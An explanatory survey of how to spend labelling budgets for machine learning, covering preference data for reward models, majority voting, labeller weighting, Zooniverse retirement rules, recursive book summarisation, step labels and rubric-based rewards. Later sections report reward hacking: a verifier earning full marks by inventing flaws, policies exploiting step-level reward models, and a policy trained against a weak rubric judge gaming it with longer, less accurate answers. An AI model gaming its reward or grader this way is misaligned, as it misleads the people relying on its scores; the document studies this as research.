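In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a source of almost free preference labels, the votes on answers in public forums. They trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With more data, the models steadily got better at spotting flawed answers, and their loss fell as a power law. On questions with a definite right answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no consistent improvement at any model size. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the models giving less weight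 to length and polish as the data grew, while some of the people and AI models that labelled the tests favoured both.

The same study also trained models on 800,000 pairs from one forum at a time. On a standard reward-model test, the model scored 84.4 with pairs from Stack Exchange, 77.0 with pairs from Reddit and 69.0 with pairs from Quora. Since the number of pairs was equal, the difference must come from what the pairs contained.

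A method can even select comparisons from which it learns almost nothing. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, one better than the other two. The method it criticises favours answers whose quality, relative to a fixed benchmark, is still uncertain. If the benchmark is the best answer, the method keeps proposing the two worse ones. Labellers then compare those with each other but never with the best answer, so the uncertainty remains.

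They prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting. That number is about 11,000 comparisons when the ratio is 10 and more than 240 million when the ratio is 20. Their alternative compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

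What a project should spend money on depends on which labels it lacks. A new astronomy project with 1,000 labels and millions of varied images needs labels of almost any kind, so more volunteers will help. Once its model recognises the common classes, most random images add little, and the project does better to look for rare ones. Chatbot developers reach that stage early. The evidence suggests that they should spread comparisons over many different prompts and collect them while the policy is changing, although most of this evidence comes from simulated labellers.

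In Asghari and colleagues' simulation, fewer than 20,000 comparisons, chosen to be informative as the policy changed, worked as well as 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. At 800 comparisons a day, the smaller set would take less than 25 days to label, and the larger set would take 250.

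## How many answers each item needs

Repeated answers make labels more reliable but reduce the number of items a project can finish, as on Active Asteroids. Preference comparisons have the same trade-off. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. If three people had judged every pair, the same effort would have covered about 700 to 1,000 pairs a week, at up to $2.10 a pair.

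### What a majority vote adds

Suppose labellers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which together is 89.6% of the time. Five answers raise this to 94.2% and seven to 96.7%, so each further pair adds less.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) shows that the benefit of extra answers also depends on how accurate the labellers are. If each labeller is 90% accurate, a majority vote of three is already right 97.2% of the time, which leaves little to gain from eight more answers. At 50% the answers are coin flips, so adding more doesn't help, and below 50% voting makes the label worse.

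The formula fails when labellers make the same mistakes, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers do with faint spirals. AI judges provide an extreme example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading language models on questions that 100 people had also answered, and found that the nine votes held about as much information as two independent ones.

### Three answers on one item or one answer on each of three

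A project that wants to train a model can spend three answers on one item or spread them over three items. A rough rule for comparing the two is that a yes-or-no label is worth

(1 − 2 × error rate)²

A perfect label is worth 1 and a coin flip is worth 0. A label from someone who is right 80% of the time is worth (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, so it takes nearly three of them to replace one perfect label. Three such labels on three different items are worth 1.08. Three on the same item, combined by majority vote, produce one label with an error rate of 10.4%, which is worth only 0.63.

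This comparison assumes that unlabelled items are free. If they cost money, three items cost more than one, and above a certain price the advantage reverses. The last column of the table gives that price as a multiple of the cost of one answer.

| Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a majority of three | Value of one answer on each of three items | Value of three answers on one item | Item price above which three answers are better |
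|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 answers |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

Active Asteroids has 18 million images waiting to be labelled, so getting another one takes almost no effort. A hospital studying a rare disease may have only a few hundred scans, which is a good reason to ask several specialists about each one.

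Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of price by adding random errors to the labels in 12 existing datasets and training decision trees on them. When each answer was right 60% of the time and an item cost three times as much as an answer, five answers per item beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

Sheng and colleagues also found that repeated answers can help more than new items even when items are free, contrary to the rough rule. On a mushroom dataset with 100 items already labelled at 60% accuracy, further answers about those items improved the model more than new items did. With 50 items labelled at 80% accuracy, new items were better. They suggest that cleaner labels may help more than new items once the learning curve flattens.

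More recent evidence mostly favours spreading answers over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three dialogue datasets in which several people had labelled the emotions. A second additional answer about an item improved predictions of the panel's votes only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, though one of the differences was not statistically significant.

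Another option is to buy one good label instead of several poor ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) set the price of a high-quality label at $1 and that of a weak one at $0.10, then trained models on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with budgets in between, and buying only good labels worked best with more than $1,024. The rough rule is to buy weak labels if they are right more than about 66% of the time, whatever the budget, so it cannot explain this result. It leaves out that a model needs a certain number of examples before it learns much, and that their quality matters more after that.

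Test sets, which measure how good a finished model is, often need many more answers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations in which spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 answers for each of a few items could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off and, according to The Decoder, found that the usual one to five answers are often too few. Much of its data concerns questions on which people's opinions differ, such as whether a comment is toxic. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two comments can have the same majority label even though far more people find one of them toxic.

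### Weighting labellers by skill

A plain majority vote counts every labeller equally. If three people are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the project would do better to ask only the best labeller. In practice, the project may not know who that is. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods that used several people's answers for an item tended to outperform methods that used only the labeller estimated to be best.

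In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate labellers' skill from their answers alone. Their method starts by treating the majority answer on each item as correct. It then counts how often each labeller gives each answer for items of each class, in a table called a confusion matrix. It uses these tables to recalculate the probable label of every item, giving reliable labellers more weight. It then updates the tables from the new labels, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

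This works only if more than one labeller answers the same item. With one answer per item, every labeller agrees with the "majority", so the method rates them all as perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) got around this in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They trained a model on the raw answers and estimated each labeller's reliability by comparing their answers with its predictions, since someone who answers at random will agree with the model less often than someone who is careful. They then retrained the model with each answer weighted by the labeller's estimated reliability.

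They proved an upper limit on the trained model's error. For a large fixed budget, that limit is lowest with one answer per item if labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. At 80%, the limit is slightly lower with three answers per item, which contradicts the rough rule. But the limit describes the worst case, and in their experiments single answers did best even with much poorer labellers. In one simulation with ten classes of image, only a fifth of the labellers knew the answers and the rest guessed, so about 28% of the labels were correct. One answer per image was still the best use of the budget. With the Dawid-Skene method, however, results improved as the number of answers per image rose from one to five.

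Khetan and colleagues also used real crowd answers about which objects appear in photographs. With a budget of 35,000 answers, using one per photograph again worked best. When they used all the answers, about nine per photograph, their method scored 0.451 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.447 for the Dawid-Skene method and 0.433 for majority voting. Training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512. Their method therefore recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy that majority voting had lost to errors in the answers.

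### Stopping when an item has enough answers

A fixed number of answers wastes effort on easy items and may be too few for hard ones. Sheng and colleagues tried collecting extra answers only for doubtful items. Choosing the items with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than treating all items equally, because it kept adding answers to a few mixed items and never rechecked items whose early answers agreed on a wrong label. A better measure of doubt is the probability that the current majority is wrong. If nothing is known about the labellers, that probability is about 6% after three matching answers and 31% after two against one. Combining this measure with the model's own uncertainty raised average model accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

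The SWAP algorithm combines such a probability with labellers' skill. Astronomers developed it for Space Warps, a Zooniverse project that searched for gravitational lenses, which are massive objects whose gravity bends light from something behind them into arcs or multiple images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes how the algorithm works.

1. Volunteers see some gold-standard images mixed in with the new ones. Space Warps used simulated lenses and images that experts had found to be empty.
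2. SWAP keeps a 2×2 table for each volunteer, with the two possible answers against the two possible truths. Two numbers are enough to fill it: how often the volunteer recognises a lens, and how often they recognise an empty image.
3. Each new image starts with a probability of containing a lens. After every answer, SWAP updates the probability using the volunteer's table.
4. When the probability falls below a lower threshold, the project retires the image, meaning that it stops asking about it. An upper threshold marks likely lenses.

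The update in step 3 is Bayes' theorem. If the current probability is P, the new one is

P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

where a is how often this volunteer gives this answer when the object is present, and b is how often they give it when the object is absent.

Take a galaxy that is either "featured", with a disk or spiral arms, say, or "smooth". It starts at 50%, and the project stops asking at 99% or 0.4%. The first volunteer has correctly identified 80% of the featured gold-standard galaxies and 70% of the smooth ones, and so calls 30% of smooth galaxies featured. This volunteer answers "featured":

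0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

Next comes a volunteer who is right 60% of the time on both kinds and answers "smooth". People with this record call 40% of featured galaxies smooth, so the probability drops only a little:

0.727 × 0.4 / (0.727 × 0.4 + 0.273 × 0.6) = 0.640

The third volunteer is right about 95% of featured galaxies and 99% of smooth ones, and answers "featured":

0.64 × 0.95 / (0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.01) = 0.994

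After three answers, the probability that the galaxy is featured passes 99%, and the project retires it with that label. A volunteer who was right half the time on both kinds of galaxy would have left the probability unchanged. One who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right, because SWAP would treat each answer as evidence for the opposite.

The number of answers an item needs also depends on its starting probability. Space Warps expected about one lens in 5,000 images, and from there the same three answers would raise the probability to only about 3%. The project's lower threshold was one in ten million, and an image typically took around ten answers to reach a threshold.

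Weighting improved the results. SWAP recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses with few false alarms, whereas a version that treated all volunteers alike never reached 80% in the project's main search. Many of the lenses SWAP missed had been shown only to inexperienced volunteers, whose answers moved the probability up and down in small steps. Showing doubtful images to skilled volunteers should reduce such misses, and Gravity Spy already matches glitches to volunteers' experience.

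Space Warps also lost much of the possible saving, because its software processed answers only once a day and images stayed on the site after they had enough answers. Volunteers gave 10.8 million answers, about 25 per image, when 3.7 million, or nine per image, would have been enough. At nine answers per image instead of 15, Active Asteroids would finish about 1,340 images a day instead of 805, still far fewer than the 5,000 new images that arrive each day.

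### Galaxy Zoo Express

Beck and colleagues measured how much volunteer effort SWAP could save in classifying galaxies. They replayed answers from Galaxy Zoo 2, where the median galaxy had 44 answers from volunteers. They used only the opening question, whether the galaxy was "simply smooth and rounded, with no sign of a disk", and counted the few "star or artifact" answers as "featured" so that there were only two classes.

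Galaxy Zoo 2 had no gold-standard items, so 15 astronomers labelled 3,496 of its galaxies. The simulation included only the 30,894 volunteers who had classified at least one of these galaxies. It processed their answers for these galaxies first, so that SWAP could estimate each volunteer's skill. It then processed three months of their remaining answers day by day, using the thresholds from the worked example.

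Most galaxies needed between 6 and 15 answers, with a median of 9. To find out how much weighting had reduced the number needed, Beck and colleagues simulated volunteers who all had the average accuracy, about 64%, and the median rose to 30. By the rough rule, an answer from someone who is right 90% of the time is worth about eight from someone who is right 64% of the time, which helps explain the increase.

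The original project needed many answers partly because later questions went only to volunteers who had answered earlier ones in a certain way, so comparing 9 with 44 would exaggerate the saving. Beck and colleagues checked how often a fixed number of answers to the opening question alone would have matched the full project's labels. Ten answers per galaxy, about SWAP's average, matched less than 90% of the time. It took 35 to reach 95%, about 3.5 times as many as SWAP needed.

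The researchers then added a machine classifier to make Galaxy Zoo Express. The classifier was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 30 decision trees. Each tree used five measurements of a galaxy's image, such as how concentrated and how symmetrical its light was. The forest trained every night on the galaxies SWAP had retired, starting on day 8 with about 20,000. By day 12 it had more than 40,000 and its accuracy had levelled off, so the system began using it to classify the remaining 230,000. It immediately retired the more than 70,000 galaxies for which it gave one class a probability of at least 90%. Volunteers continued classifying the rest.

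| | Original project | SWAP | SWAP and random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of volunteers' answers | 430 | 92 | 32 |
| Galaxies finished | 285,962 | 226,124 | 210,803 |
| Answers used | 14,144,142 | 2,298,772 | 936,887 |
| Answers per galaxy | 49 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Agreement with the original labels | – | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| Share of featured galaxies found | – | 99.0% | 94.0% |

The forest retired about 98,000 galaxies and the volunteers about 112,000. Most of the forest's contribution came at the start, and the harder galaxies then went to the volunteers. The forest was also more useful for smooth galaxies than for featured ones. It retired about 20% of the featured galaxies, while the volunteers retired more than 50%.

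Agreement with the original labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the crowd's majority can be wrong. The forest classified 7,060 galaxies as featured when the crowd had called them smooth. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most were featured, many of them disks without obvious spiral arms. Most of SWAP's disagreements with the crowd were over galaxies where the original vote had been close, and another 40 volunteers might have reversed the majority.

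A live project would probably save a different amount. The replay gave SWAP all the gold-standard answers before it started on the other galaxies, but new volunteers would have to supply them as they went along, which would leave less time for new images. But half of the volunteers in the replay had classified only one or two gold-standard galaxies, and none had received feedback, so better training might save more. In separate simulations of image labelling, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) found a much smaller gain. Stopping at a confidence threshold let a fixed budget cover about 23% to 50% more images.

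Stopping early also discards information. A model that learns from vote fractions, as Zoobot does, needs them to be reasonably precise. If volunteers split evenly on a galaxy, the typical error in the fraction is about 0.08 with 44 answers and 0.17 with nine. SWAP handles only yes-or-no questions, but Galaxy Zoo 2 asked a series of questions about each galaxy. A very skilled volunteer's answer can be almost enough to reach a threshold, so SWAP sometimes retires a galaxy after two answers. Beck and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum number of answers.

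Simple retirement rules have already saved work in live use. Camera CATalogue, a Zooniverse project that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, used to collect five answers per image. *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, 2018) reports that retiring an image when the first two volunteers agreed with a model's prediction cut volunteers' effort by 43% without reducing overall accuracy. *Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) tested a method for combining the boxes that several people draw around objects in an image. Four volunteers per image were enough for a reliable result on more than 96% of test images, although the task was only to find shapes with more than four sides.

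Some items never reach a threshold. In the SWAP replay, 8% of the galaxies were unfinished at the end. Some needed more of the original answers, but others had used nearly all of theirs and were still undecided. If this happens to much of a dataset, Dickinson advises checking whether professional astronomers can agree on a sample. If they can, the volunteers may not have understood the question, and the project should consider changing it.

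## Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones

A question can also be split into smaller ones, as Galaxy Zoo did in a later round when it asked a series of short questions about a galaxy's shape. Splitting can replace a judgement that takes an expert hours with several that take minutes. It saves time only if the small judgements take less time in total than the large one, and it is accurate only if the large judgement follows from the small ones.

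### Summarising a book from its passages

A labeller has to know a novel to judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books without asking the labellers to read them. In their method, recursive decomposition, the model summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries, until one summary covers the whole book.

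1. Software cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word, so a passage is about 450 words long.
2. A model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees summaries of earlier passages, which tell it what has happened so far.
3. Software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in turn. A typical book has about 20 summaries at this level.
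4. The process repeats, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

Labellers worked on single tasks in this tree. They first wrote example summaries, then compared pairs of summaries that the model had written, and the researchers trained the model on these comparisons with RLHF. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, which above the first level consisted of other summaries.

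Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Labellers usually compared three summaries of a passage, which spread the reading over three comparisons and brought the average time per comparison down to 1.8 minutes. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and writing a summary took over an hour more. In those 13 hours, a labeller could make about 430 comparisons of passage summaries.

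Splitting the task saved time because the model filled in the rest of the tree, so labellers could work on a few points in each of many books. It would have saved nothing if people had done all the parts. Reading and summarising 200 passages at 6.5 minutes each takes about 22 hours, which is longer than reading the book and summarising it whole. Wu and colleagues estimate that their labellers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books in the time they needed for 100,000 example summaries and comparisons.

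To test the result, labellers did read 40 whole books, all popular ones from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were still clearly worse.

A model trained only on labels from the bottom of the tree (the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the one summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels. Labels from the higher levels therefore brought no measurable improvement. The last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not find out why.

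### What gets lost between levels

Small losses at each level add up. If every level keeps 95% of the important facts, 86% remain after three levels (0.95³) and 81% after the four levels of a typical tree. At 90% per level, only 66% remain after four. These rates are invented, but Wu and colleagues saw the effect in their ratings, where whole-book summaries scored well below summaries at any single level.

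Mistakes in lower-level summaries also carry into the levels above. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level sees the summary but not the chapter, and so has no reason to object. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so worse summaries led to worse labels.

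One remedy is to let labellers and models go back to the book when a summary looks odd. Wu and colleagues liked the idea, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can take in 128,000 tokens, or most of a novel. Such a model can do without most of the levels. The labeller still needs 12 hours to read the book, so the tree remains useful as an index that lets labellers trace a doubtful claim in the final summary to one passage. Omissions are harder to catch this way because there is no claim to trace.

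Judging a text in parts can miss qualities that belong only to the whole. Wu and colleagues found that their models' book summaries often read like lists of events. One early model, trained only on example summaries, interrupted its account of Barack Obama's memoir to introduce a woman named Laura with breast cancer, then moved on to Middle East policy. Splitting a book can also hide what matters in it. An early detail in a mystery may matter only because of the ending, and resentment between two characters may build through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary. More training on the final summary could in principle help, but the researchers had trouble getting training to work at the higher levels, where the model summarises earlier summaries. They left open which tasks people can safely split.

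### Labelling the steps of a solution

Solutions to maths problems are easier to split, because they already consist of steps and a labeller can see everything before the step being judged. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with ones trained only on whether the final answer was right.

A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and most of the ones labellers saw looked convincing but had wrong answers. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative, or neutral (for instance, valid but misleading), and stopped at the first mistake. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

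Stopping at the first mistake limits the labeller's work. Without an answer key, a labeller has to find a mistake before rejecting a solution, so marking where the mistake is takes little extra effort, and the reward model learns where the solution went wrong as well as that it did. For these particular problems, though, a program can check the final answer with almost no human effort, so step labels had to be more useful than those automatic labels to justify the extra work.

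The step-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of those steps is at 20% instead, the score drops to 17%. Multiplication suits mathematics because one false step can invalidate everything after it.

In the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem.

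| Method of choosing a solution | 500 test problems | 234 questions from recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% correct | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The exam questions covered calculus, physics, chemistry and contest mathematics, and the methods chose among 100 solutions to each question. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the labellers and smaller reward models all learned from the same solutions. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data.

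Step labels helped partly because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer marks them as correct. When the large model labelled whole solutions instead of steps, small models trained on those labels did noticeably better than those trained on the answer key, but still worse than those trained on step labels. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between step and answer labels on primary-school mathematics. It also used a weaker model and much less human feedback, so easier problems may not be the only reason for the different result.

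### Step labels without labellers

Few projects can afford 800,000 step labels, and most later work tries to produce them automatically. Math-Shepherd, a method introduced in 2023, has a model finish a partial solution many times. If seven of eight attempts reach the right answer, the last step of the partial solution was probably sound, and if none do, it was probably a mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that this still requires a known final answer.

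A model can also reach the right answer after a bad step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from repeated attempts were worse than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. So it kept a solution only if the repeated attempts and the judge located the same mistake. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained, and a reward model trained on them was much better at finding mistakes than one trained on all the automatic labels.

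Two methods reduce the need for human labels further. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge each step and then the whole solution, but rewards it only for the overall verdict, on the idea that it has to follow the steps to get the verdict right. Human step labels are still useful as benchmarks and as starting material for such methods, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

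DeepSeek tried step-level rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and the policy learns to exploit a reward model that judges steps. Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, write that training on final answers took models from poor to near-perfect results in some mathematics contests within a year. This weakens the case for step labels wherever a program can check the answer.

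A proof has no final answer to check, and DeepSeek split the judgement differently for proofs. Experts scored whole proofs as complete (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). DeepSeek trained a model, called the verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. But the verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. The experts therefore also graded its lists, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, which is easier than finding flaws.

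This division eventually made the experts unnecessary for most of the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the second model voted on every analysis that reported a flaw. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it upheld no reported flaw, the proof got a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and checks showed that its labels agreed well with those of experts. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

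### Rubrics

Medical advice has neither a final answer nor steps that a labeller can check one at a time. A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria instead, and a model checks each answer against them. The usual way to turn the results into a reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood and how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric, with the weights used in training, to an imaginary answer that does the calculation and then recommends all 780.

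| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | Yes |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

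The answer scores 2.7 out of 5.3, or 51%, although following it could harm the patient. When points are added up, those earned for good arithmetic can make up for those lost for a wrong dose. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but the score is harder to explain.

Adding up the scores for each criterion also limits the effect of a single mistake. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gets one wrong, the total is off by only a tenth, and random mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

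The best-known collection of expert rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI also had physicians check 29,511 answers against 34 criteria that many conversations share. This produced 60,896 grades to compare with those given by a model.

The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". An F1 score combines the share of true cases that a grader finds with the share of its findings that are true. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if the two outcomes are equally common. OpenAI reported 0.709 for its model GPT-4.1 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on 3,000 of the answers.

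That is well short of perfect, but physicians also disagree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement of about 0.79 to 0.81 between three newer models and experts in medicine and science, and describes this as within the range of agreement between people. How far physicians agree also depends on which model's answers they grade. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians apply Chinese medical rubrics to the same cases. Their agreement fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models whose answers they agreed on most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

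### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with another model as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
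| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on them. But training with rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice test of advanced science by up to 7% compared with training with a judge that had no rubric, so the benefit extends beyond tests graded with rubrics.

Some criteria are easier to learn than others. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, and the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about facts and content remained unmet.

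With enough training, a policy also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak judge and regularly checked the criteria it had newly learned to satisfy. In medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The policy's HealthBench score peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% throughout, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

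About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer contained only one. Splitting such criteria further should prevent many of these mistakes. In another fifth, the judge had accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. To address this, *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs the judge to require correct substance and ignore tone, headings and overlap in topic.

A better judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. When the three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they picked those from the policy trained with the strong judge over the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they picked the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and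 2.91 lower for concision.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics reward. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to avoiding something. HealthBench's human-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, 76% to 22%. Experts can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. The evidence is a correlation from single training runs, and the results were judged by models, but all three models agreed on the direction of each change.

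Developers can add criteria for what to avoid, but these have to be well chosen. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such criteria from model-written rubrics, the score did not change, perhaps because a model has trouble predicting which mistakes matter. Developers can also reward whole answers alongside separate criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines rubric scores with comparisons between answers. On HealthBench, the comparisons raised the improvement only from 13.4% to 14.6%, but they contributed more in creative writing, where the criteria are more subjective.

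### The cost of writing criteria

Some rubrics take an expert ten hours to write, and they save time only if a developer uses them often. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers each time a prompt came up in training. If a prompt comes up five times, its ten-hour rubric grades 80 answers, which works out to seven and a half minutes of the expert's time per answer. Wu and colleagues' labellers needed only 1.8 minutes to compare two summaries of a passage. A rubric used for only 80 answers therefore makes sense only for judgements that would otherwise take an expert a long time.

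However, a rubric can be used to grade the policy's newest answers immediately, without a new batch of comparisons. It may still need revision, because the policy can develop faults that the experts did not foresee.

Models can do much of the rubric writing. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics were at least as good as the physicians' if the model had a reference answer. An expert could then write one good answer per prompt and leave the criteria to the model. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) removes the need for the expert's answer too, by having the model being trained write its own reference answer and derive a rubric from it. These rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' for two of the three models tested, and less well for the third.

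A single rubric for all prompts would be even cheaper, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* used one fixed rubric and got HealthBench results competitive with those from question-specific rubrics. Its method also introduces criteria in stages, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings. In all three studies, the researchers used HealthBench's physician-written criteria to test whether the cheaper rubrics worked.

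## Dividing the labelling between people and machines

A model that can write a rubric can also draft labels for a person to accept, correct or reject. A project can also divide the items, as Galaxy Zoo Express did when it left the easier galaxies entirely to the machine and sent the rest to people. How much human time this saves depends on how fast people can check the machine's work and how well the project can tell when the machine is wrong.

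### When a draft saves time

Suppose a radiologist takes 10 minutes to outline a tumour and 2 minutes to check a model's outline. If she redraws every bad outline from scratch, the average time per scan is

checking time + (share of bad drafts × labelling time)

With 80% good drafts, that is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes, so she works two and a half times as fast. With 10% good drafts it is 11 minutes, and she would do better to ignore the model. Drafts save time when

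share of good drafts > checking time / labelling time

which here means more than 20%.

If she can repair a bad outline in 5 minutes instead of redrawing it, no scan takes more than 7 minutes, so even poor drafts save time. But perfect drafts still take 2 minutes each to check, so they can't make her more than five times as fast. For a larger speedup, a project has to make the checks faster or skip some of them.

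Machine-drafted labels save little time when checking them takes about as long as labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd labellers to mark the themes in quotes from group discussions about COVID-19 vaccination. Labellers without help took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. Part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time. A labeller has to read the quote and think about its themes either way, so the draft replaces only a few clicks.

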